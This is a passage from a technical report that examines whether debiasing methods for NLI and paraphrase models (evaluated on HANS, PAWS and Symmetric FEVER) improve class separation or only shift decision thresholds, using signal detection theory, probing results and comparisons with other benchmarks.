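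Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable. When a text leaves something open, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have none. This is a reasonable concern about training data, including data that researchers reweight for debiasing, but a balanced test set doesn't remove knowledge from a model. In Symmetric FEVER, the evidence settles every claim, so a model should not need a default. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A fact-checking system that relied on its default instead of new evidence would have kept getting the claim wrong after that. But the set doesn't test what a model does when evidence is missing.

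### Diagnostic tests and leaderboards

Supporters of challenge sets can reply to Bowman and Dahl that a diagnostic test can be useful without covering a whole task. Bowman and Dahl accept such tests, and they propose something similar for social bias, with researchers reporting results on specialised test sets beside those on a main benchmark.

This defence fits symmetric FEVER best, since Schuster and colleagues recommended using it in addition to the ordinary FEVER evaluation. It only partly fits the other two. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to diagnose specific shortcuts, but they also wrote that it could measure progress. Zhang and colleagues presented PAWS as a way to drive progress on models that use sentence structure, and published a large training set with it.

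Later papers on debiasing have usually reported ordinary accuracy as well, as a diagnostic approach requires. Utama and colleagues also reported results for each PAWS label separately, which shows what kind of error a method reduces. But the main result is often a single score on the challenge set, which authors use to compare methods. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, for example, emphasise that their gains on Symmetric FEVER significantly surpass those of the earlier method by Schuster and colleagues. Comparing methods this way treats the challenge set as a leaderboard and gives researchers a reason to tune their methods to it.

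Such comparisons can also contain simple errors. A table in *Learning from others' mistakes* lists Schuster and colleagues as using a product of experts and scoring 57.46% on symmetric FEVER. Their debiasing method was actually reweighting, which scored 61.6%. The 57.46% matches the average they published for ordinary BERT, so the table makes their method look almost useless.

Bowman and Dahl's criticism therefore applies to much of the later use of these sets, but not to the sets themselves. A gain on HANS can be evidence that a model handles full-overlap pairs better, but it supports the claim that one debiasing method produces better NLI models than another only if results on other kinds of pair agree.

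### Training on data built like the test

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, show how far a benchmark score can depart from the ability it is supposed to measure. They studied MathNet-Retrieve, which tests whether a search model can find another version of the same mathematics problem. A language model wrote those versions from a fixed prompt. They trained two copies of a search model on 6,145 examples each. A different language model wrote the first copy's examples using the benchmark's own prompt, while a computer algebra system made and checked the second copy's examples. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each model ranked a correct answer first.

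| Test | No extra training | Algebra examples | Benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathNet-Retrieve, easy part | 8.3 | 17.1 | 62.4 |
| Same problem printed in two languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 66.3 |
| Same problem reprinted in one language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

Training with the benchmark's prompt raised the benchmark score by 54 points but made the model worse at finding real duplicates. Training only on English could explain the loss across languages, but accuracy also fell on reprints in a single language. On MELD, another mathematics benchmark, however, similar training improved both the benchmark score and performance on duplicates across languages.

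When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, BERT did very well on other pairs from those templates. But when they left out the entailed passives and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

Debiasing methods that train only on ordinary MNLI pairs don't have this advantage, so their gains on HANS are better evidence of a general improvement. For PAWS, the concern applies to any model that has trained on the official PAWS pairs. Habibullah and colleagues used real duplicates as a check. The equivalent for PAWS would be naturally occurring question pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, but QQP has only about 200 of these.

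## Whether models discriminate better or only change their threshold

A model can score higher on PAWS or HANS by answering "no" more often, without getting better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Utama and colleagues suspected that the debiasing methods of 2019 might be "simply biasing models to other directions".

A threshold shift changes how readily a model gives one label without improving how well it separates the two classes. Ordinary BERT, for example, calls nearly every PAWS pair a paraphrase. If it required a higher probability before answering "yes", it would get more non-paraphrases right and more paraphrases wrong. Its overall accuracy could still rise a lot, because most of the Quora pairs in PAWS are non-paraphrases.

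### PAWS results by label

Utama and colleagues report accuracy on each label separately, averaged over five runs, so we can check whether the models discriminate better or only change their threshold. The last three columns of the table are original to this report.

| Model | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Overall | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.9% | 9.8% | 34.3% | 0.57 | −1.58 |
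| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7% | 51.7% | 56.8% | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0% | 19.8% | 39.8% | 0.49 | −1.09 |

The overall figures assume that 28% of the pairs are paraphrases, as implied by the totals in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* for BERT and confidence regularization.

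The symbols d′ and *c* come from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that an observer has a certain amount of evidence on each trial and answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas. If *H* is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, and *F* is the share of "yes" answers when "no" is right, then

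d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two classes' average evidence, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a model that can't tell the classes apart. With the best threshold, a model gets 69% of each class right if d′ = 1 and 84% if d′ = 2. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the model answers "yes" too readily.

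BERT answers "yes" to 96.9% of the paraphrases and to 90.2% of the other pairs, so d′ = *z*(0.969) − *z*(0.902) = 1.866 − 1.293 ≈ 0.57. With product of experts, these rates fall to 71.0% and 50.1%, so d′ = *z*(0.710) − *z*(0.501) = 0.553 − 0.003 ≈ 0.55.

Two of the methods gained more than 20 points of accuracy by changing their threshold, with no gain in sensitivity. If BERT kept its d′ of 0.57 and moved its threshold until it accepted only 71.0% of the paraphrases, it would reject 50.8% of the non-paraphrases, close to the 49.9% that product of experts rejects.

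### How far to trust these numbers

The calculation assumes that the evidence for both classes follows normal distributions with equal variance, which can't be checked with only one pair of accuracies per model. The calculation also uses accuracies averaged over runs, which gives a slightly different result from computing d′ for each run and then averaging.

The test set is also small. It has only about 190 paraphrases, so BERT's d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2 from the sampling of test pairs. The differences between the four models are therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the debiased models could have made a modest gain in sensitivity that the test set is too small to detect.

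There is also some evidence against the sceptics. Under the equal-width assumption, a d′ of 0.57 would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 42%. Zhang and colleagues measured only 35% for their BERT, which had about the same accuracy, and that area corresponds to a d′ nearer 0.3. If Utama and colleagues' BERT ranked pairs as badly as theirs, moving its threshold could have raised its average accuracy over the two labels to about 56% at most. Product of experts reached 60.5%, so it may have learned a little about word order, but most of its 20-point gain would still come from the threshold.

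### The same calculation on HANS

The two labels are equally common in HANS, but a model can still gain accuracy from a threshold shift if its old threshold was far from the best one. Rajaee and colleagues report accuracy on each half of HANS for BERT and RoBERTa, averaged over three runs. The table lists accuracy on entailed pairs first, and d′ is again this report's calculation.

| Training | BERT, halves | BERT, all | BERT, d′ | RoBERTa, halves | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, d′ |
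|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 epochs | 98.5 / 29.3 | 63.9 | 1.63 | 98.5 / 48.2 | 73.3 | 2.12 |
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 99.0 / 32.6 | 65.8 | 1.88 | 97.8 / 48.2 | 73.0 | 1.97 |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8 / 55.9 | 73.8 | 1.54 | 88.1 / 69.7 | 78.9 | 1.70 |
| Product of experts | 71.6 / 62.2 | 66.9 | 0.88 | 79.3 / 71.4 | 77.0 | 1.38 |

Both debiasing methods raised accuracy but lowered d′ for both models. Product of experts nearly halved BERT's d′. On these figures, ordinary BERT with a well-placed threshold would score about 79% on HANS, more than either debiased version.

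That last figure is uncertain because small changes in accuracy near 100% cause large changes in *z*. Ordinary BERT's 98.5% on entailed pairs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs, and d′ would be 1.38 if the true value were 97.3% and 2.20 if it were 99.7%. The 1.54 for forgettable examples is inside that range, so there is no good evidence that this method made BERT's separation worse. The 0.88 for product of experts is well below it.

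HANS also departs from the assumptions of signal detection theory more than PAWS does. Its 30 templates differ greatly in difficulty, so the evidence for all non-entailed pairs is unlikely to follow a single normal distribution, and a d′ for the whole set only roughly summarizes how well a model discriminates.

### A debiasing method with no idea of the shortcut

Focal loss is a useful comparison because it does not specifically target overlap. It multiplies the ordinary loss on an example by (1 − *p*)ᵞ, where *p* is the model's own probability for the correct label, so examples the model already gets right count for less. Debiased focal loss replaces *p* with a bias-only model's probability for that label. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on MNLI with different values of γ. Raising γ from 0 (ordinary training) to 5 increased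 accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 59.5%.

The results for the lexical overlap part of HANS show where this gain came from:

| γ | Entailed | Non-entailed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 7.2% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 90.9% | 23.9% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 15.2% | 90.5% | 0.3 |

At the strongest setting, the model had gone from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything. Rajič and colleagues also found that focal loss generally lowered the model's confidence in its answers, and that accuracy on MNLI's hard pairs fell from 76.1% to 74.4% at γ = 5.

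They then added 1,000 HANS pairs to the training data, enough for a model to learn the distinction. BERT reached 94.2% on HANS with the ordinary loss but only 67.6% with focal loss at γ = 5. If focal loss helped a model separate the classes, it should not have lowered accuracy when the training data included enough examples to learn from. Even the original gain depended on when training stopped. They normally ended a run when the loss on held-out MNLI pairs was lowest. Without this rule, ordinary training reached 64.8% and focal loss 65.2%.

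### Moving the threshold directly

The most direct test is to keep the model fixed and vary only the probability it needs before it answers "entailment". *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* did this for two versions of BERT on HANS. Ordinary BERT could already distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs, but only with a very high threshold. After a second round of training on the forgettable examples, the best threshold was the usual 0.5. The paper describes this effect as recalibration.

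This result does not depend on any assumption about normal curves, and it comes from the inventors of the method, who had no reason to understate the method's benefits. The method is still useful because the second round of training moved the model to about the right threshold without using any HANS pairs. For ordinary BERT, the researchers could find the right threshold only by looking at the HANS labels.

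Seo and Han (2024) built a method on this idea, mainly for images, in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*. They multiply a trained model's score for each class by a constant before picking the highest. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. For example, if only the "no" score is multiplied by nine, the model answers "yes" only when its original probability for "yes" is above 0.9.

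On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ordinary training reached 34.5% accuracy on the group where accuracy was lowest. Each group is a combination of the label and a misleading attribute. Rescaling raised this accuracy to 82.8% with no further training. JTT, a debiasing method that trains a second model with more weight on the first model's errors, scored 75.1%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the training data, scored 88.4%.

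Seo and Han also compared methods at every possible scaling instead of one, by measuring the area under each method's best trade-off curve between worst-group and average accuracy. Ordinary training scored 83.0. The four methods that trained without group labels scored between 74.1 and 82.9, and the three that used them scored between 83.6 and 87.3. So most of the apparent advantage of the first four disappeared once the threshold was also tuned for ordinary training. These experiments used photographs, which are only an analogy for sentence pairs, and choosing the scaling constants required a validation set with known groups. Papers on HANS and PAWS rarely make this kind of comparison.

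### A threshold shift can also mean less reliance on overlap

It is tempting to conclude that if the gain is a threshold shift, the model relies on overlap as much as before. That doesn't follow. Suppose that a model's evidence for entailment is

*s* = *m* + *a* · *o*,

where *o* is the word overlap, *a* is how much weight the model gives it, and *m* is everything else the model has gathered from the pair. In HANS, *o* is always 1, so every pair has the score *m* + *a*. If debiasing reduced *a* to zero and left *m* unchanged, the score of every HANS pair would fall by the same amount. This has the same effect as raising the threshold. The model would no longer use overlap at all, and d′ on HANS would not change.

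Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but the argument still applies to product of experts in particular. This method trains the main model to leave out whatever the bias-only model contributes to the log-probabilities, and that contribution is the same for pairs with the same shortcut features. If the method did only what its designers intended, it would mostly shift the threshold on HANS.

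Both sides can therefore be partly right, because the model may have stopped treating overlap as proof of entailment, as supporters of debiasing believe, without getting better at working out who did what to whom. A higher d′ would require an improvement in *m*. Debiasing could produce one by making the model learn more from counterexamples, but this isn't guaranteed.

If the argument is right, the shift should be confined to pairs with high overlap. If a model has simply become more reluctant to answer "yes", it should reject more low-overlap pairs too. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* allows a rough check because it splits the ordinary development sets at average overlap. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after the second round of training on examples that a bag-of-words model forgot.

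| Pairs | "Yes" is right, high overlap | "Yes" is right, low overlap | "No" is right, high overlap | "No" is right, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −4.8 | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| QQP | −3.6 | −1.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The model became more reluctant everywhere, and about twice as much so at high overlap. Part of the change was specific to the shortcut and part of it was a general move towards "no". The losses were also larger than the gains. On high-overlap QQP pairs, d′ fell from 2.39 to 2.23. (The MNLI figures count a confusion of neutral with contradiction as an error, so one cannot calculate d′ from them.)

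Ravuru and Srivastava also show that a model can rely less on the patterns without discriminating better. In their test with rewritten MNLI pairs, product of experts reduced the average change in BERT's probabilities by 52%, though this varied a lot between runs. Another method, which retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups of examples, reduced it by 62% but scored no better on HANS than ordinary training. A general loss of confidence would also make the changes smaller, so the percentages may overstate how much less the models relied on the patterns.

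### Adding PAWS pairs to the training data

If debiasing on QQP mostly moves the threshold because QQP has so few counterexamples, adding some should help. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 of the Quora pairs in PAWS to the QQP training data in stages and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so.

As the number of added pairs grew, ordinary BERT got better at rejecting non-paraphrases and slowly got worse at accepting paraphrases. Product of experts showed the same pattern more strongly, reaching 93% accuracy on non-paraphrases while its accuracy on paraphrases fell to about 40%. With all 2,500 pairs, confidence regularization had the best overall accuracy, at 77.05% compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT.

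With product of experts, d′ is about 1.2, twice as high as without PAWS pairs, so the model learned to distinguish the classes better. Its threshold also became too strict, so it answered "no" more often and dropped to 40%.

For the other two models, overall accuracy sets a lower limit on d′. Always answering "no" would score 69% here. An accuracy of 71.63% requires a d′ of at least 0.8, and 77.05% requires at least 1.25. All three models therefore separated the classes better than any of the four trained on QQP alone. It is still unclear whether confidence regularization separated them better than ordinary training, because BERT could also have had a d′ of 1.25 and a badly placed threshold.

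### Evidence that separation improves

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from He and colleagues. They report an F1 score for each label on each part of HANS, not accuracy. Since each part has as many entailed as non-entailed pairs, the two scores are

F1 (entailed) = 2*H* / (1 + *H* + *F*) and F1 (non-entailed) = 2(1 − *F*) / (3 − *H* − *F*),

and solving these equations gives *H* and *F*. The table shows the results for the lexical overlap part. The conversion and d′ are this report's.

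| Model and training | Entailed | Non-entailed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 99% | 4% | 0.6 |
| BERT, product of experts, hypothesis-only | 96% | 69% | 2.3 |
| BERT, product of experts, handcrafted features | 87% | 62% | 1.4 |
| BERT, without the examples a bag-of-words model solves | 3% | 98% | 0.1 |
| Decomposable Attention, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Decomposable Attention, product of experts, handcrafted features | 78% | 19% | −0.1 |

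When the bias-only model was a hypothesis-only model, BERT gained 65 points on non-entailed pairs and lost only 3 on entailed ones. A threshold shift could not have produced this change, because with a d′ of 0.6 the best threshold would get about 62% of each half right, whereas the debiased model averaged 83%.

The improvement in separation looks real, but it may not come from unlearning the shortcut that HANS tests. He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, and longer training alone sometimes raises HANS scores. The method that did best here was also not aimed at overlap, since it uses a hypothesis-only model, which cannot measure word overlap because it does not receive the premise. On subsequences, the BERT debiased this way still got only about 14% of the non-entailed pairs right.

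The other rows show what a threshold shift looks like in the same experiment. BERT's answers reversed almost completely when it was trained without any of the examples that a bag-of-words model solves, because high overlap tends to go with non-entailment in the remaining examples. Decomposable Attention gets no information about word order, but debiasing still raised its F1 score on non-entailed pairs from 0.5 to 27.1. A model can therefore score higher on the difficult half of HANS without any ability to do the task.

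Ravuru and Srivastava's more recent results show entailment accuracy on HANS that is sometimes lower than their text states. They write that it stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE, which erases directions associated with the shortcuts from a model's representations. That would mean product of experts made its large gain on non-entailed pairs with very little loss on entailed ones. However, entailed accuracy can be calculated from their table, which gives overall accuracy and the three non-entailed scores. BERT trained with product of experts averages 32.9% on non-entailed pairs and 63.8% overall, so its accuracy on entailed pairs must be 2 × 63.8 − 32.9 ≈ 94.8%. The table below repeats this calculation for other methods.

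| Model and training | Entailed, calculated | Non-entailed | Overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 99.4% | 5.4% | 52.4% | 0.90 |
| BERT, product of experts | 94.8% | 32.9% | 63.8% | 1.18 |
| BERT, JTT | 85.2% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 98.5% | 50.5% | 74.5% | 2.18 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 97.1% | 58.9% | 78.0% | 2.12 |

For BERT, product of experts seems to have improved separation somewhat. If the stated 97% is right, d′ is 1.44 instead of 1.18. This evidence is weak because the ordinary model's accuracy on entailed pairs is so close to the ceiling that small differences change d′ substantially, from 0.72 at 99.0% to 1.27 at 99.8%. The debiased model's results also varied widely, with three runs scoring 37%, 51% and 75% on non-entailed overlap pairs. For RoBERTa, accuracy rose by 3.5 points while d′ stayed about the same. JTT raised BERT's accuracy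 by almost 6 points but lowered its d′.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied product of experts to CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or not. They divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by which of eight identities each comment mentions. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 66.0%, but the average over all groups went from 77.7% to 77.6%, so the method spread the errors more evenly without reducing them.

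Step-by-step reasoning helped at least one prompted model discriminate better, rather than only changing its threshold. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the larger Llama 3 gained accuracy on non-entailed constituents and lost some on entailed ones, but its d′ rose from −0.2 to 0.5. The negative value means that, without reasoning, the model was slightly more likely to answer "entailment" when that was wrong than when it was right.

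Threshold shifts explain most of the gains on PAWS when models are trained only on QQP, and a large part of the gains on HANS. The results of He and colleagues are the main exception and are worth repeating with equal training time and several runs.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could resolve much of this with results they already have. They could at least report accuracy on both halves of a test set. Neither Utama and colleagues nor *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* gives results by label on Symmetric FEVER, so readers cannot repeat the calculation there. A model can also gain on that set just by answering "not enough info" less often.

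Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, removes the advantage of guessing the more common label. On PAWS, where always answering "no" would give 50%, BERT scores 53.4%, confidence regularization 55.4%, product of experts 60.5% and learned-mixin 60.7%. But balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. With a d′ of 0.57, BERT could reach 61% just by moving its threshold, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a debiased model separates the classes better.

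That takes a measure that uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The usual choice is the area under the ROC curve, which plots *H* against *F* for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher probability of entailment than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise AI-written text, converts this area into sensitivity with the formula

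d′ = √2 · *z*(area).

A d′ calculated this way doesn't depend on the model's threshold, and it avoids most of the problems with accuracies near 100%. If a study has only the model's answers, the log-linear correction helps with scores of exactly 0% or 100%, for which *z* is infinite. It adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials.

*Represented but misread* also tests whether signal detection theory fits the models, by changing the order of the answer options and by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If the theory fits, both changes should move the threshold without changing sensitivity. One could do the same on HANS by telling a prompted model what share of the pairs are entailed.

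A fair comparison would also tune the ordinary model's threshold on high-overlap pairs from outside the test set. If a debiased model still had higher balanced accuracy and a larger area under the curve over several training runs, it would have learned to distinguish pairs that the ordinary model confuses.

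## Whether gains carry over beyond the targeted shortcut

A model can improve on HANS without improving on much else. The improvement may be limited to the constructions in HANS, to pairs with full word overlap, or to the word-overlap shortcut.

### Constructions missing from the training data

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT then got nearly every HANS pair right, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM did equally well. Decomposable Attention, which has no information about word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell six points.

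A model could get such a score by memorising 30 templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the added pairs and testing the model on those six. For seven constructions, they left out the entailed and the non-entailed template together. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, with entailed pairs first.

| Construction | Trained on MNLI alone | HANS-like pairs added, but not these |
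|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("behind the manager") | 100 / 25 | 100 / 97 |
| Relative clauses ("who the tourists saw") | 99 / 18 | 100 / 84 |
| Adverbs ("certainly", "probably") | 100 / 8 | 96 / 84 |
| Joined clauses ("and", "or") | 100 / 1 | 100 / 44 |
| Reported clauses ("remembered that", "said that") | 99 / 22 | 43 / 98 |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 100 / 50 | 3 / 100 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 100 / 0 | 97 / 17 |

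BERT clearly succeeded with adverbs, recognising that "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails "The lawyers resigned" and that the same sentence with "probably" doesn't, although none of the added pairs illustrated this difference. It must have already learned how the words differ, and then learned from the other templates that the difference matters. ESIM, which has no pretraining, got only 33% of the "probably" pairs right. But BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly every pair with a clause after "because" or "unless".

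For passives and for the overlap pairs with "and", each label was left out of the added training pairs in a separate experiment, so those pairs always included the same construction with the opposite label. BERT got 0% of the held-out passives right whichever label was missing, and seems to have given every passive the label of the passives it was trained on. With "and", it got all of the held-out entailed pairs right but only 8% of the held-out non-entailed ones.

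Averaged over all 30 templates, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56%, and accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 97% to 73%. The sensitivity d′ was about 0.75, which is not clearly different from its value for MNLI alone (0.7 to 0.9, depending on rounding). The average is crude because some templates were near 0% and others near 100%, but it suggests that the real transfer was limited to certain constructions.

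McCoy and colleagues also used a 2018 test by Dasgupta and colleagues that is unrelated to the HANS templates. It pairs comparisons whose two sides are swapped. For example, "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" does not entail "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". The vocabulary differs from that of HANS, and many of the sentences are implausible. Training with all the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, so BERT had not simply become more reluctant to answer "entailment". McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy on long sentences rose less because most HANS sentences are short.

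### Pairs with less than full overlap

In every HANS pair, all the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise, so a HANS score doesn't measure how a model does on pairs with less overlap. Rajaee and colleagues divided all of SNLI into seven groups by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI. The last two columns of the table give d′ and the criterion *c*, calculated from BERT's accuracies. A negative *c* means that the model answers "entailment" too readily.

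| Overlap | RoBERTa, entailed / non-entailed | BERT, entailed / non-entailed | BERT, d′ | BERT, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 / 17.6 | 99.7 / 13.3 | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| 80% to under 100% | 95.9 / 92.7 | 92.9 / 83.0 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 91.5 / 84.5 | 85.2 / 86.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 85.8 / 90.2 | 74.2 / 91.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 20% to under 40% | 78.5 / 93.8 | 64.5 / 95.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
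| Above 0% to under 20% | 68.6 / 96.0 | 55.5 / 96.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| None | 77.2 / 93.6 | 61.6 / 95.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The strong tendency to answer "entailment" appears only at full overlap. At low overlap, both models have the opposite tendency, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. BERT misses over a third of the entailed pairs that share no words, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside". Below full overlap, BERT's ability to separate the classes hardly changes, but its threshold for answering "entailment" rises almost steadily as overlap falls.

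It is reasonable for a model to predict entailment somewhat less often when overlap is low, because low-overlap pairs in the training data are usually not entailed. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI has labelling errors, especially among the rarer combinations of overlap and label.

Longer fine-tuning, forgettable examples and product of experts all raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap but lowered it on entailed ones, especially for BERT. Product of experts produced the largest gain. At low overlap, the debiased models did about as badly as the ordinary ones, or somewhat worse.

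The debiased models seem to still rely on overlap, but with a learned exception for full overlap. A model that had stopped relying on overlap would have about the same threshold for predicting entailment at every level of overlap, so it would also accept more of the entailed pairs that share few words. The result also counts against the simplest sceptical account, that the models became equally reluctant to predict entailment for all pairs, because they would then have lost far more accuracy on low-overlap entailment.

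The methods may have failed here because they did not target low overlap. The product of experts used TinyBERT as its weak learner, not a model of overlap. A bias-only model that takes the share of overlapping words as input, like the one Clark and colleagues built, could in principle correct for bias at both high and low overlap.

### An independent NLI test

Rajaee and colleagues also tested their models on WANLI, an NLI set that does not target any one shortcut. GPT-3 generated its pairs and crowdworkers filtered them. Product of experts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% for BERT and from 59.7% to 73.4% for RoBERTa. Forgettable examples added only about two points for either model, though they had helped BERT much more on HANS. Longer fine-tuning added about one point.

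Product of experts raised accuracy by 14 points on WANLI, an unrelated test, but the gain could come partly or largely from predicting "non-entailment" more often. Otherwise, it would be the best evidence so far that debiasing improves inference in general. Accuracy on WANLI depends heavily on which labels a model tends to predict, and Rajaee and colleagues do not report it by label. BERT with no fine-tuning got only 42% of MNLI right but scored 58.0% on WANLI, slightly more than fine-tuned BERT. After training on 128 MNLI examples, BERT did better on MNLI (52.7%), but it labelled almost every HANS pair as entailment and scored only 45.1% on WANLI. Product of experts also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by four points.

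### What probes find in debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input, to detect full word overlap. They trained other probes to detect whether the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and whether a hypothesis or claim contained a negative word.

Probe accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a probe can reach high accuracy by training on many examples even if the information is hard to extract. They therefore also measured description length. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a model's representations of 1,000 pairs, but only the sender knows which pairs have full overlap. If half of them do, telling the receiver takes 1,000 bits without help from the representations. With help, the sender can transmit the answers in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the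 answers sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. Each answer then costs

−log₂ *p*(correct answer)

bits, which is 1 bit if the probe is guessing and 0.15 bits if it gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. The total is the description length. It is short if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

Compression is the length without help from the representations divided by the length with their help, so higher values mean the information is easier to extract. In theory it is 1 for useless representations, but a BERT with random weights reached 1.4, so 1.4 is a better baseline for the table. The results are for models trained on MNLI, and HANS accuracy covers only non-entailed pairs.

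| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
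| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the shortcut easier to detect, and every debiasing method makes it even easier. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4, compression rose further. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, while the best score on symmetric FEVER rose from 56.0% to 62.2%.

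They conclude that the more a method improves a model's predictions, the more accessible the shortcut becomes. Across debiased models, the correlation between compression and improvement on the challenge set was 0.36 for overlap and 0.63 for subsequences on MNLI, and 0.75 and 0.67 on SNLI. For negative words on MNLI, it was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only seven or eight models, too few for any to be significant at the 5% level.

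The link between robustness and how easily the shortcut can be probed also has exceptions in both directions. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, although compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. On MNLI, some models became easier to probe for negative words without improving on the hard pairs. There is good evidence that debiasing usually leaves the shortcut in the representation, but weaker evidence that a more robust model must contain more of it.

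Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general properties of a sentence, such as its tense and whether its subject is singular, and found that debiasing made almost no difference. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, compression was 2.41 after pretraining, 1.61 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.67 on average after debiasing. BERT lost much of its accessible information about word order during fine-tuning, and debiasing restored hardly any of it. One would expect a larger change if HANS scores rose because the model encoded syntax better in general.

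### Whether the model still uses what it represents

The probing results may mean that debiased models still use the shortcut and that debiasing only adjusts the final answer. Alternatively, a model may have to represent overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that easier extraction of the bias is not necessarily bad.

Probes can't decide between these readings, but removing the information offers some evidence. Joshi and colleagues found that removing overlap information from RoBERTa hurt its performance on the pairs that debiasing is meant to help with. Ravuru and Srivastava got a similar result with LEACE, which erases shortcut directions from a representation. It raised BERT's accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed HANS pairs to between 34% and 50%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 72%. The resulting d′ was only about 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.9 for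 ordinary BERT. With RoBERTa, accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 59%. These results favour the second reading, but not conclusively, because erasure can also destroy useful information that lies in the same directions.

The low-overlap results favour the first reading, since the debiased models' answers there still varied with overlap. Both readings can be partly right if the models need overlap information to handle HANS pairs and also keep using it as a shortcut elsewhere.

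Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when a model can't use the shortcut at all. They split each input into a part *B* that contains the shortcut, such as the words the two sentences share, and the rest, *R*. Their model learns to generate *R* from *B* and a label. To classify a pair, it picks the label under which *R* is most probable, following Bayes' rule:

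*p*(*y* | *B*, *R*) ∝ *p*(*R* | *y*, *B*) · *p*(*y* | *B*).

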